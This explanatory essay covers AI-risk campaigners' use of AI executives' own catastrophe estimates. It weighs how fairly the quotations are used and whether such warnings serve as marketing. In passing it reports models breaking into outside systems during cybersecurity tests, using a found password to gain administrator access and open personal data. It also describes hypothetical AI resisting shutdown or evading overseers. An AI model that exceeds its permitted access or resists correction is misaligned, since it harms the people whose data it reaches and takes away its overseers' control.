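# Campaigns that quote AI executives' own odds of catastrophe back at them

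## Who quotes AI executives' own odds of catastrophe, and why?

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence companies have said in public that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and a few have put a percentage on it. Campaigners who want to slow or stop the work quote these remarks back at them. On 21 March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, before walking on to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Michaël Trazzi, an organiser, told local television that AI able to automate AI research could endanger the human race. Trazzi added that researchers were not the only people warning of this: "it's the lab CEOs themselves". (A "lab" here is a company that builds the most advanced AI.) *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) printed the remark, and Futurism repeated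 it.

In his appeal to the chief executives, Trazzi uses his opponents' own admission of the danger, so he does not have to prove it independently. Groups with quite different aims now use this kind of argument.

### What the words mean

These percentages are called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The campaign group PauseAI defines it in its *List of p(doom) values* as the probability of very bad outcomes from AI. People usually use the term to mean AI taking over from humanity, but PauseAI also counts an AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a cyberattack that causes social collapse, and a nuclear war that AI sets off. The group warns that the people on its list don't all define the term the same way, and that many don't say what period their probability covers. A 10% chance within ten years is a very different claim from a 10% chance ever.

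Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that nobody has a scientific way to calculate the odds of AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, has put them at 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

"Extinction" is a narrower term than "doom" because it means the death of all humans. In *Extinction from AI*, the British-American campaign group ControlAI insists that it means this literally, as the death of everyone, everywhere on Earth. Someone can therefore think a catastrophe is fairly likely and extinction much less likely.

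Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially every intellectual task. ControlAI uses a stricter definition: AI that could beat any person, company or nation at any job. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better AI systems, which then do the same. The odds concern these future systems. Axios reported in September 2026 that that year's International AI Safety Report had judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

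### The sentence the executives signed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, but few came from the leading labs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

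Two months later, on 30 May, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, which Altman did sign. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so it had the support of the heads of all three companies then leading the field. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including senior figures at Microsoft and two of the most cited scientists in computing, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Neither Musk nor anyone from Meta's leadership was on the list at its release.

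Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Hendrycks kept it to one sentence so that people who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy could still agree on it, and because a menu of 30 policies would have diluted the message. The center also wanted to create "common knowledge", so that anyone with the same fear would know how many others shared it.

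The timing also suited the executives, because signing committed them to nothing beyond what they were already asking for. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to discuss AI regulation, and Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for government intervention. A week before the statement appeared, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

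The journalist David Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, argued that the letter's whole appeal to AI companies was that it flattered their technology's power while leaving them free to carry on. PauseAI argues in its *FAQ* that businesses normally play down the dangers of their products, and that these ones signed because they know the danger is real. It adds that scientists and activists had been warning of extinction since the early 2000s, while the companies took up the subject only in May 2023, after Hinton had left Google to speak freely. Altman is the exception, having written about the risk on a private blog in 2015. This chronology counts against the idea that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't rule out that they found the fear useful once others had spread it. Nor does it affect Meyer's point that signing left them free to carry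 on.

The 2023 extinction statement gave campaigners a text they could quote without relying on an interview or a leaked remark. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that staff had verified each signature by email or personal contact. But DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the signatories of the one-sentence statement had not said what the risks were, how severe they thought them, or who should deal with them.

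The signed sentence about extinction contains no percentage. The numbers come from interviews and podcasts, and campaigners present them alongside the sentence. Amodei, for example, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. ControlAI prints the signed sentence near the top of its explainer and Amodei's range further down the same page, although his range covers something broader than extinction.

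Since then, the companies' heads have not signed anything on extinction that is as useful to the campaigns. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that a handful of current employees at the three labs signed the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but no corporate leader there did. Of the eight companies it lists, only the Chinese developer Z.ai had a chief executive who signed, Peng Zhang. A closer match came in July 2026, when 1,134 people from AI companies, including Amodei, asked Washington for a way to slow AI down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded, "They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

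### A pause, a ban or ordinary regulation

The groups that quote the executives want different things, which is easy to miss because their opening lines are so alike.

A pause halts AI development for a time or until a condition is met. PauseAI, a network of volunteers with a nonprofit at its centre, wants governments to impose one worldwide. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for every UN member state to sign, with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs before they start. Developers could train general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. Narrow tools, such as software that spots cancer in scans, would stay legal. In its 2026 campaign, *AI is not just coming for your job*, the group said the builders of the most dangerous systems must first prove to independent evaluators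 that those systems are safe.

Stop the AI Race asks for less, and asks companies instead of governments. On its page for the March 2026 march, the group made a single demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing if all the other labs do the same. It based this demand on executives' own words, quoting them on their willingness to stop as well as on the danger. Hassabis had said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Amodei had said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. The narrow demand won over at least one marcher, Sloan (2026), who praised its elegance in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* after a second march in July, and who would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general.

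Other groups want a ban, and Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience in San Francisco, wants a permanent one. It calls on governments to outlaw AI smarter than humans and to destroy existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4. It also wants to prohibit AI-generated images, video, audio and text. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), its tactics, which include barricading company entrances, break with an older AI safety movement that preferred to work with labs and think tanks. Citing AI companies' own admissions of risk is central to what Stop AI does. In its proposal, the group says its protests are meant to tell the public that companies are building this technology "even though they themselves admit" it might cause extinction.

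ControlAI works through legislatures to get superintelligence banned worldwide, and reports having briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries. It opens its campaign page by saying that experts warn of extinction and that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent it. To support the warning, it cites the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk and names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023 and for a ban on developing superintelligence in 2025. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

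What a group wants to halt, and what would let the work resume, tells a reader more than whether the group calls for a "ban" or a "pause". The institute's "ban" has a condition for lifting it, which makes it a kind of pause. PauseAI's "pause" could be permanent, because PauseAI accepts that the problem of controlling such systems may have no solution, and in that case it would never allow them. Stop AI rules out ever resuming the work, arguing that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever.

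Ordinary regulation is different because it lets the companies keep building under rules. Altman supported such rules in 2023, including a government licence for the makers of the largest models. The Center for AI Safety's request at the time was also moderate. In its press release, Hendrycks spoke of guardrails and new institutions and did not mention stopping.

The center has since taken a sharper tone. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's stock market debut, it led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". The statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It uses the company's own warning to attack its reputation, but gives no odds and proposes no law.

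Campaigners can use the same quotation to support all these demands because the 2023 signatories agreed that the risk deserved priority but left open what to do about it. Their signatures therefore don't endorse any particular campaigner's remedy. Altman responded to the risk by calling for licences, while a guest commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI starts from the same acknowledgement by the chief executives and calls it common sense to prevent superintelligence outright.

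### What the quotation does for a campaigner

Explaining how an AI system might kill everyone takes time. The listener has to follow why its goals might diverge from ours, how it could copy itself or evade its overseers, and why nobody would manage to switch it off, and may object at each step. Reporting what the people building AI believe takes one sentence and requires no technical knowledge on either side. This matters to a group like ControlAI, whose staff find that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI.

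A percentage makes this easier still, since people can compare it with risks they already know. PauseAI includes Russian roulette and BASE jumping among the scientists and executives on its list. In its FAQ, the group asks readers whether they would board a plane if its engineers saw a 14% chance of a crash. That figure is the average from a survey of AI researchers, not an executive's own estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also uses a plane comparison, in which Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Inside a lab, the article adds, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but outsiders tend to hear it as a safety engineer's finding.

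Quoting executives also gives a small group authority that it lacks. Opponents have long dismissed talk of extinction as science fiction. On the day the 2023 statement came out, the linguist Emily Bender urged people to worry about the real harms that companies do and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. The head of OpenAI can answer that charge much more credibly than a protester with a placard, so campaigners take care to say whose opinion they are passing on. PauseAI calls its fear of extinction "the position of the people building the technology", and ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* tells readers that the concern is not niche, because "even the AI CEOs" share it. The appeal is stronger if the admission looks like a statement against interest, which people tend to believe because it seems to harm the speaker. Meyer objected that this admission did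 the executives very little harm.

Finally, a company cannot easily disown the source. It can call a critic ignorant or an outside forecast alarmist, but the signatures belong to its own leaders, and outsiders keep the records. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four senior Anthropic figures who signed in 2023: Dario Amodei, the company's president Daniela Amodei, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. An executive can still say that the words meant something milder or that the outlook has changed. The RUSI commentary accuses the chief executives of doing roughly this, claiming that they now prefer "to cloud the issue" in the hope of escaping regulation.

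## What did the executives say, and do campaigners quote them fairly?

The executives did make the best-known statements about AI catastrophe attributed to them, and campaigners mostly quote the words correctly. The mistakes are about what the words refer to. Amodei's percentages cover anything that goes very badly for civilisation, but they often appear in arguments about human extinction. Altman's starkest lines contain no percentage. Of the statements campaigners use most, only one, which Musk made in March 2025, gives both odds of human extinction and a period of years.

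| Speaker and date | Words | Event | Odds and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2015 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Extinction | None |
| Altman, June 2015 | "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | No number, no period |
| Altman, January 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | The worst case | None |
| Amodei, October 2023 | "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Catastrophe for civilisation | 10% to 25%, no period |
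| Hassabis, October 2023 | "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change" | AI risks in general | None |
| Musk, February 2025 | "only 20% chance of annihilation" | Annihilation | 20%, no period |
| Musk, March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilating humanity | 10% to 20% within 5 to 10 years |
| Pichai, June 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | "p(doom)", undefined | No number, no period |
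| Amodei, September 2025 | "things go really, really badly" | Undefined | 25%, no period |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Yes" | Superintelligence as the greatest threat to mankind | None |

### Altman's remarks, 2015 to 2025

Altman wrote his most quoted sentence on a personal blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He meant the worst threat rather than the most likely one. He considered other threats "more certain to happen", such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. But he doubted that such a virus would kill everyone, and he thought a superhuman machine could.

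He wrote that most people in the field felt such machines were "many, many years away", and that he found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether to expect them in ten years or a hundred. But he thought somebody would very likely build one eventually.

The full post is more alarming than its first sentence. Altman thought an evil machine was less likely than one that cared little about people either way and wiped them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of the resources that people live on. He wrote that for humanity to survive the arrival of such a machine "may not be possible." Campaigners quote him fairly when they present the opening sentence as a warning of extinction, but he gave no odds or date, so the sentence doesn't show that he thought extinction was close.

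Altman's remark about "great companies" is harder to take at face value. He made it on stage in June 2015, at a conference Airbnb organised, while talking about the growing market for AI. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) reported him as saying that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Taken literally, this means the world will probably end, which goes beyond anything in the blog post of four months earlier, but it sounds more like a dry joke.

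Altman's joke reflected a real worry. In the same interview, he said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such work. The joke is good evidence that he saw both danger and profit in AI in 2015, but poor evidence of the odds he would have given if asked for a number.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman described the best and worst outcomes he could imagine. He said the best was so good that talking about it makes a person sound crazy. The worst was "lights out for all of us", and he stressed that this was important to say. Fortune (2023) reported that month that he considered the technology's future a toss-up, which suggests even odds. The "lights out" quote is fair to use as a statement of what Altman believed could happen, but it doesn't support even odds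 because it doesn't indicate how likely he thought the worst case was.

The latest of these statements dates from autumn 2025, when Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, interviewed Altman, apparently for the first episode of the podcast MD MEETS. ControlAI records that Altman answered "Yes" when asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence. The question is ControlAI's paraphrase, so only the "Yes" is Altman's own word.

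The rest of Altman's interview supports the alarming reading. *Sam Altman's latest warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction* (Bilge and Miotti, 2025), published in ControlAI's own newsletter, lists three ways Altman thought things could go "super wrong". People could use an obedient AI to make weapons. An AI with a goal of its own could resist anyone who tried to shut it down, or billions of people could come to rely on AI advice until, in effect, everyone did what the AI told them. As in 2023, he wanted global governance modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

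Altman had sounded calmer days earlier in *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025), an interview with Axel Springer's reporters in Berlin. Asked whether AI might one day brush people aside like ants, he replied that AI was a tool that people could align with human values, and "I don't think it'll treat humans like ants." He also conceded that such a capable tool might have consequences nobody understood, so the two interviews don't contradict each other. Given his "Yes" in the later interview, campaigners can cite the 2015 sentence as an opinion he still holds, as long as they don't attach odds to it.

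### Amodei's percentages

Amodei has given a figure at least twice. He put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, in a statement ControlAI dates to October 2023. He hedged the range with "might be" and didn't specify a time period. His description could include a war or a collapse that most people survived.

The 25% figure on its own comes from a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, where Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". Again, he didn't say over what period.

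Those two figures add up to 100%, so if Amodei meant them exactly, a disappointing future would have to count as either wonderful or terrible. He was probably expressing a rough balance of hope and fear, and he described the event even more vaguely than he did in 2023.

Amodei has also spoken about extinction itself, but without giving odds. In July 2017, before he co-founded Anthropic, he raised the fear that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human ability in every area, could destroy humanity, and he could see no "reason in principle why that couldn't happen". Six years later he signed the statement on extinction risk. Campaigners can therefore say that Amodei thinks AI could cause extinction and that he sees up to a one-in-four chance of things going terribly wrong. If they combine the two into "a 25% chance of extinction", they attribute to him an estimate he didn't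 give in either statement.

### Musk, Pichai and Hassabis

Musk comes closest to giving odds of extinction. In February 2025, as ControlAI quotes him, he rated a good outcome "like 80% likely" and saw "only 20% chance of annihilation". He was offering reassurance, as the "only" shows, but annihilation is the outcome that campaigners worry about. A month later Senator Ted Cruz asked him how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", and when Cruz asked for a timeframe he said "5 to 10 years".

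Together, Musk's two answers imply that almost all the danger falls in the next decade, since he put the total risk at 20% and the risk within ten years as high as 20%. More likely, he had one rough number in mind and didn't revise it when Cruz asked for a deadline. His tone that year was relaxed. In July, after his company xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said that AI would most likely be good. Axios reported that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

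Musk's answer to Cruz is still the best quotation the campaigns have, because he specified both the event and the period. They can fairly quote it as odds of human annihilation if they keep the "maybe 10%".

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, discussed p(doom) on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025 without naming a number. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but said he was optimistic because a high risk would partly correct itself, as all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent the disaster. His "underlying risk" is therefore the risk before people respond to it. Quoting the phrase is fair only if that argument is included, because otherwise he appears to be sounding an alarm when he was explaining why he is hopeful.

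Hassabis signed the 2023 statement, so he belongs among the executives who have warned of extinction, but not in a list of odds. In October 2023 he urged governments to take AI as seriously as climate change, and warned the world against responding as slowly as it had to the climate. In February 2025 he said that the view that there is nothing to worry about "seems insane". He gave no percentage and did not mention extinction in either remark. ControlAI has to go back to June 2011 for a number from Google DeepMind, when the company's co-founder Shane Legg considered the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI. "I don't know," Legg said. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

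### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

In autumn 2026 campaigners gained a company document to quote alongside the interviews. In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Straits Times reported the warning on 29 September in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), and the full prospectus became public on 26 October. Anthropic acknowledged that even people "within our organization" worried about this, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

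Anthropic linked the danger to misuse, weapons and highly autonomous systems. It warned that misaligned systems, which behave in ways their makers did not intend, could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

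A prospectus has a different legal standing from an interview. Amodei gave his 25% on stage, in reply to a question, and nobody could sue him over it. Securities law requires a company selling shares to tell buyers what could go wrong, and a company that conceals a serious risk may have to answer for it in court. The State of AI, a news and analysis site, describes such risk factors as a legal representation of what management believes could go wrong. It contrasts them with Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, which did the company little harm and helped set it apart from its rivals. Lawyers also review the text. Weeks before the wording came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firm working on Anthropic's listing and included its own attempt at the clause.

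All this makes the warning hard to dismiss as a careless remark. But the same liability gives a company good reason to list every danger it can think of, since leaving one out could prove expensive and including a remote one does little harm. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, by Mills' figures, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing before its own listing. Much of it concerns ordinary business matters such as computing contracts. A danger's inclusion shows that the company and its lawyers thought it worth disclosing, but not how likely they thought it was.

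The press soon strengthened the wording. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) replaces "catastrophic or existential risks" with the end of humanity in its headline. Researchers usually also count the permanent ruin of civilisation as an existential risk, even if some people survive, so the headline keeps only the gravest meaning. In November, Elliot Callender, a hunger striker outside Anthropic's offices, demanded that the company label its products "AI might kill everyone". TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) says that Anthropic had already warned of this in its prospectus.

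That paraphrase is acceptable because "might" is as cautious as Anthropic's "could", though it still leaves out the milder half of the phrase. Campaigners can fairly say that Anthropic formally warned its investors of existential risk, but not that the company confirmed Amodei's percentages, because the warning includes no odds.

### ControlAI's collection of quotations

Many of these statements reach the public through lists that campaigners keep. ControlAI has one of the fullest, with quotations from more than 40 people, and describes it on its campaign site as covering "catastrophic risks from AI, up to and including extinction". That description is accurate, and readers can see from it that not everyone on the list is talking about human extinction.

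ControlAI is careful in other ways too. It gives each quotation a date and a link to a source. It prints Cruz's questions as well as Musk's answers, so readers can see that the senator brought up the killer robots. It keeps Musk's "only" and Legg's "I don't know". It quotes Pichai's reasons for optimism at length, while Axios cut them to a few words. When it quotes Musk's October 2014 remark about AI as the biggest existential threat, it keeps his "If I were to guess". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) omits that qualifier and reports that Musk "called AI humanity's 'biggest existential threat'".

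ControlAI dates Altman's "great companies" remark to July 2015 and includes the words "created with serious machine learning", which Weinberger's report lacks. But the Future of Life Institute had already republished Weinberger's shorter version on 6 June, in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). Either ControlAI has the month wrong or Altman used the line twice. The meaning is the same in both versions.

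ControlAI's omissions matter more to readers. It rarely names the occasion of a quote, so Altman's "great companies" joke appears among serious warnings with no sign that he was talking about a market. It also omits his remark about $100 billion for safety research. It quotes the 25% that Amodei gave at the September 2025 conference but leaves out his 75% and his dislike of the question.

The speakers' more hopeful remarks are mostly absent. In November 2023 Altman said in an interview that he didn't think we would all go extinct and that he expected the future to be great. His entry omits this and has nothing between the extinction statement of May 2023 and June 2025. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, appears with a comment from December 2023 on how destructive AI weapons could be. In an interview that same month, he said AI tools were much more likely to help and even save humanity than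 to harm it.

A politician or journalist who knows Altman only from ControlAI's page would think him far gloomier, and far more consistent, than he has been. Bilge and Miotti wrote in ControlAI's own newsletter that Altman had played down the risk since mid-2023, and they suspected that he wanted to avoid adding to the pressure for regulation. But a list of warnings doesn't have to include reassurances, and ControlAI doesn't claim to give a balanced portrait of anyone.

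### What changes in the retelling

The most serious change is to the event Amodei was estimating. On the page where it recruits the public, ControlAI prints his 10% to 25% among quotations introduced as being about company ambitions and "the risk of extinction from superintelligence". His 2017 remark that AI could destroy humanity appears directly above it. The page gives no dates, and a reader naturally takes the two quotations as a single thought, that AI could kill everyone and the chance is up to a quarter. Both quotations are genuine, but that impression is false, because he said them six years apart and the percentage refers to a broader event than extinction.

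ControlAI's newsletter does much the same with the later figure. Bilge and Miotti write that Altman is not alone in believing superintelligence could cause human extinction, and cite Amodei's 25% as an example.

Journalists have made the same change more bluntly. In Fortune, Nolan defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, then gives 10% to 25% as Amodei's number. Axios defined the term the same way when it first reported his 25%, although Amodei had objected to the term and answered in his own words. A campaigner who takes "a 25% chance that AI destroys humanity" from the news may be repeating a journalist's error in good faith.

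ControlAI also overstates the statement the executives signed. It writes on its campaign page that the heads of the biggest companies warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The signatories asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but did not say whether the risks were equally large. ControlAI also claims on the page that AI companies believe the benefits of superintelligence "are worth risking human extinction". That may be a reasonable inference from the companies' conduct, but none of the executives quoted there put it that way.

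Old remarks can mislead readers when quoted without their dates. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* gives Altman's 2015 sentence as proof that the leaders of AI companies "are warning us", and identifies him as the one "who builds ChatGPT". When he wrote it, he led no AI company, and ChatGPT was more than seven years away. Using the quotation this way was misleading until October 2025, because Altman had spent two years sounding more cheerful. His "Yes" to Döpfner fixed most of the problem, and PauseAI could fix the rest by adding the two dates.

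An undated quotation can also be attributed to the wrong document. On 28 October 2025 a Bermudian newspaper, The Royal Gazette, published *AI superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity, says Sam Altman*, which reported that Altman had said this in "the letter released last week". The letter was the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, which Altman had not signed. A reader would conclude that the head of OpenAI was now asking governments to ban what his company was building. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes the same sentence but avoids the mistake by adding "as Altman once wrote".

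People quoting a range tend to give only its highest figure. Axios wrote in September 2025 that Amodei had previously said 25%, but his earlier statement was 10% to 25%. It has also twice given Musk's estimate as "as high as 20%", which is true but omits his "maybe 10%". Campaigners and headline writers both have an interest in the higher number. The lower one matters just as much to what the speaker meant, since giving such a wide range is mostly an admission that he doesn't know.

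The loosest reading comes from a critic of Altman in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, which says he "thinks human extinction is a best-case scenario". The argument rests on a 2017 blog post in which Altman speculated that humans might be the first species to design its own descendants, and might then fade away. Such a future arguably amounts to the end of humanity, but that is the critic's conclusion about Altman's utopia, and it would be unfair to quote it as Altman's own hope.

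Even accurate figures can mislead when they are listed together. In September 2026 Axios put Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction alongside Musk's "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei may be no more worried than Hinton, even though his number is higher, because his 25% covers many disasters that Hinton's figure leaves out. The list also gave no time period for any of the three figures. That same week Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, which is a more alarming claim than Amodei's despite the lower number.

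## What is the argument, and does it hold?

A campaigner who repeats an AI executive's odds of catastrophe may be making any of four arguments: that the estimate is evidence of real danger, that the executive is behaving inconsistently, that nobody asked the public, or that no one should be allowed to take such a risk. Campaigners rarely separate these arguments in speeches or on placards, although a reply that refutes one may leave the other three unanswered.

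| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The executives know the technology well. Admitting that it is dangerous costs them something. People rarely make costly admissions that are untrue. | The danger is probably real. |
| Inconsistency | The executives say AI may kill everyone. They are building it. Nobody who believed that would build it without a very good excuse. | They are insincere, or they are acting wrongly. |
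| Consent | Exposing people to a serious risk of death requires their permission. The companies admit to exposing everyone. Nobody has asked the public. | The companies may not go on without permission. |
| Intolerable risk | Society forbids other industries to run risks above a strict limit. The executives' odds are far above any such limit. AI deserves no exemption. | Governments should stop the work until the risk is below the limit. |

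### How much an admission proves

The strength of the evidence argument depends on how likely the executives would be to say such things if AI were safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, makes this precise. It multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

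In this invented example, a listener starts with a 10% belief that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. (The 10% is the listener's confidence in that claim, not anyone's p(doom).) The head of an AI company then says publicly that it is dangerous. If saying so would do him a lot of harm, he might say it half the time when the claim is true and a tenth of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 5, so the odds become 5 to 9 and the listener's belief rises to about 36%.

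Now suppose that alarming talk attracts investors and journalists. The same man might then make the claim 55% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false. The ratio is only 1.1, so the odds become 1.1 to 9, and the listener's belief rises from 10% to about 11%.

Campaigners usually quote several executives, which could greatly strengthen the case if the admissions were independent. Three independent admissions that harmed the speakers' own interests would raise a listener's estimate from 10% to 93%, while three that did no such harm would raise it only to 13%. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei work in the same small field and signed the same sentence, so their signatures are closer to one admission than to three.

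The argument also assumes that the executives are in a position to know the odds. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI industry claims, raised this doubt about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but thought some of Coxon's claims lay outside his expertise. He told readers not to worry about the scenario Coxon had warned of.

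AI chief executives know how their models behave in tests, but that gives them less insight into a machine nobody has built, or into how governments would respond to it. People who already expected AI to transform the world were also more likely to found AI companies, so it is not surprising that founders hold strong views about its power.

### Do warnings of doom sell the product?

The evidence argument depends heavily on whether a warning harms or benefits the speaker, so the charge of doom marketing bears directly on it. Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes the charge in a Fortune article, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He notes that AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering share sales at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He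 argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Such a machine, he adds, could surely also handle routine office work such as email.

Coxon had insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio answered that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that it helps the sale "intentional or not". Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so proof that the executives are sincere wouldn't refute him. His argument makes their warnings weaker evidence, because a listener can't tell a sincere executive from an opportunist if both profit from the same words, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

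Other critics go further. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), treats the warnings as a demand for investment, since a technology that could destroy humanity is also worth a massive share of society's resources. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, claims that the industry imposed the whole story on the public. Ball's claim is too strong, because the companies came late to the subject.

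The charge also divides the campaigners. Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI, hosts Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), which calls the executives' odds "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that promotes it by exaggerating its power. Jones mocks the round numbers and complains that journalists repeat them without asking for evidence. If he is right, campaigners who print a chief executive's percentage on a banner are helping the company sell its products.

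The best evidence for the charge is that the companies that warn the most have raised vast sums. Jacobin observes that talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business". But the warnings may not have helped either, and to show that they did, a critic would need to find investors or customers who bought because of them. Serazio's own research doesn't fit the theory well. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, in advertisements for using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. The companies seem to sell convenience in their advertising, though investors may respond to a different pitch than television viewers do.

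The journalist Garrison Lovely made the best-known reply in late 2024, arguing that if warning of extinction were good for business, most technology chiefs would be doing it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Elon Musk was the only serving head of a big one who said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

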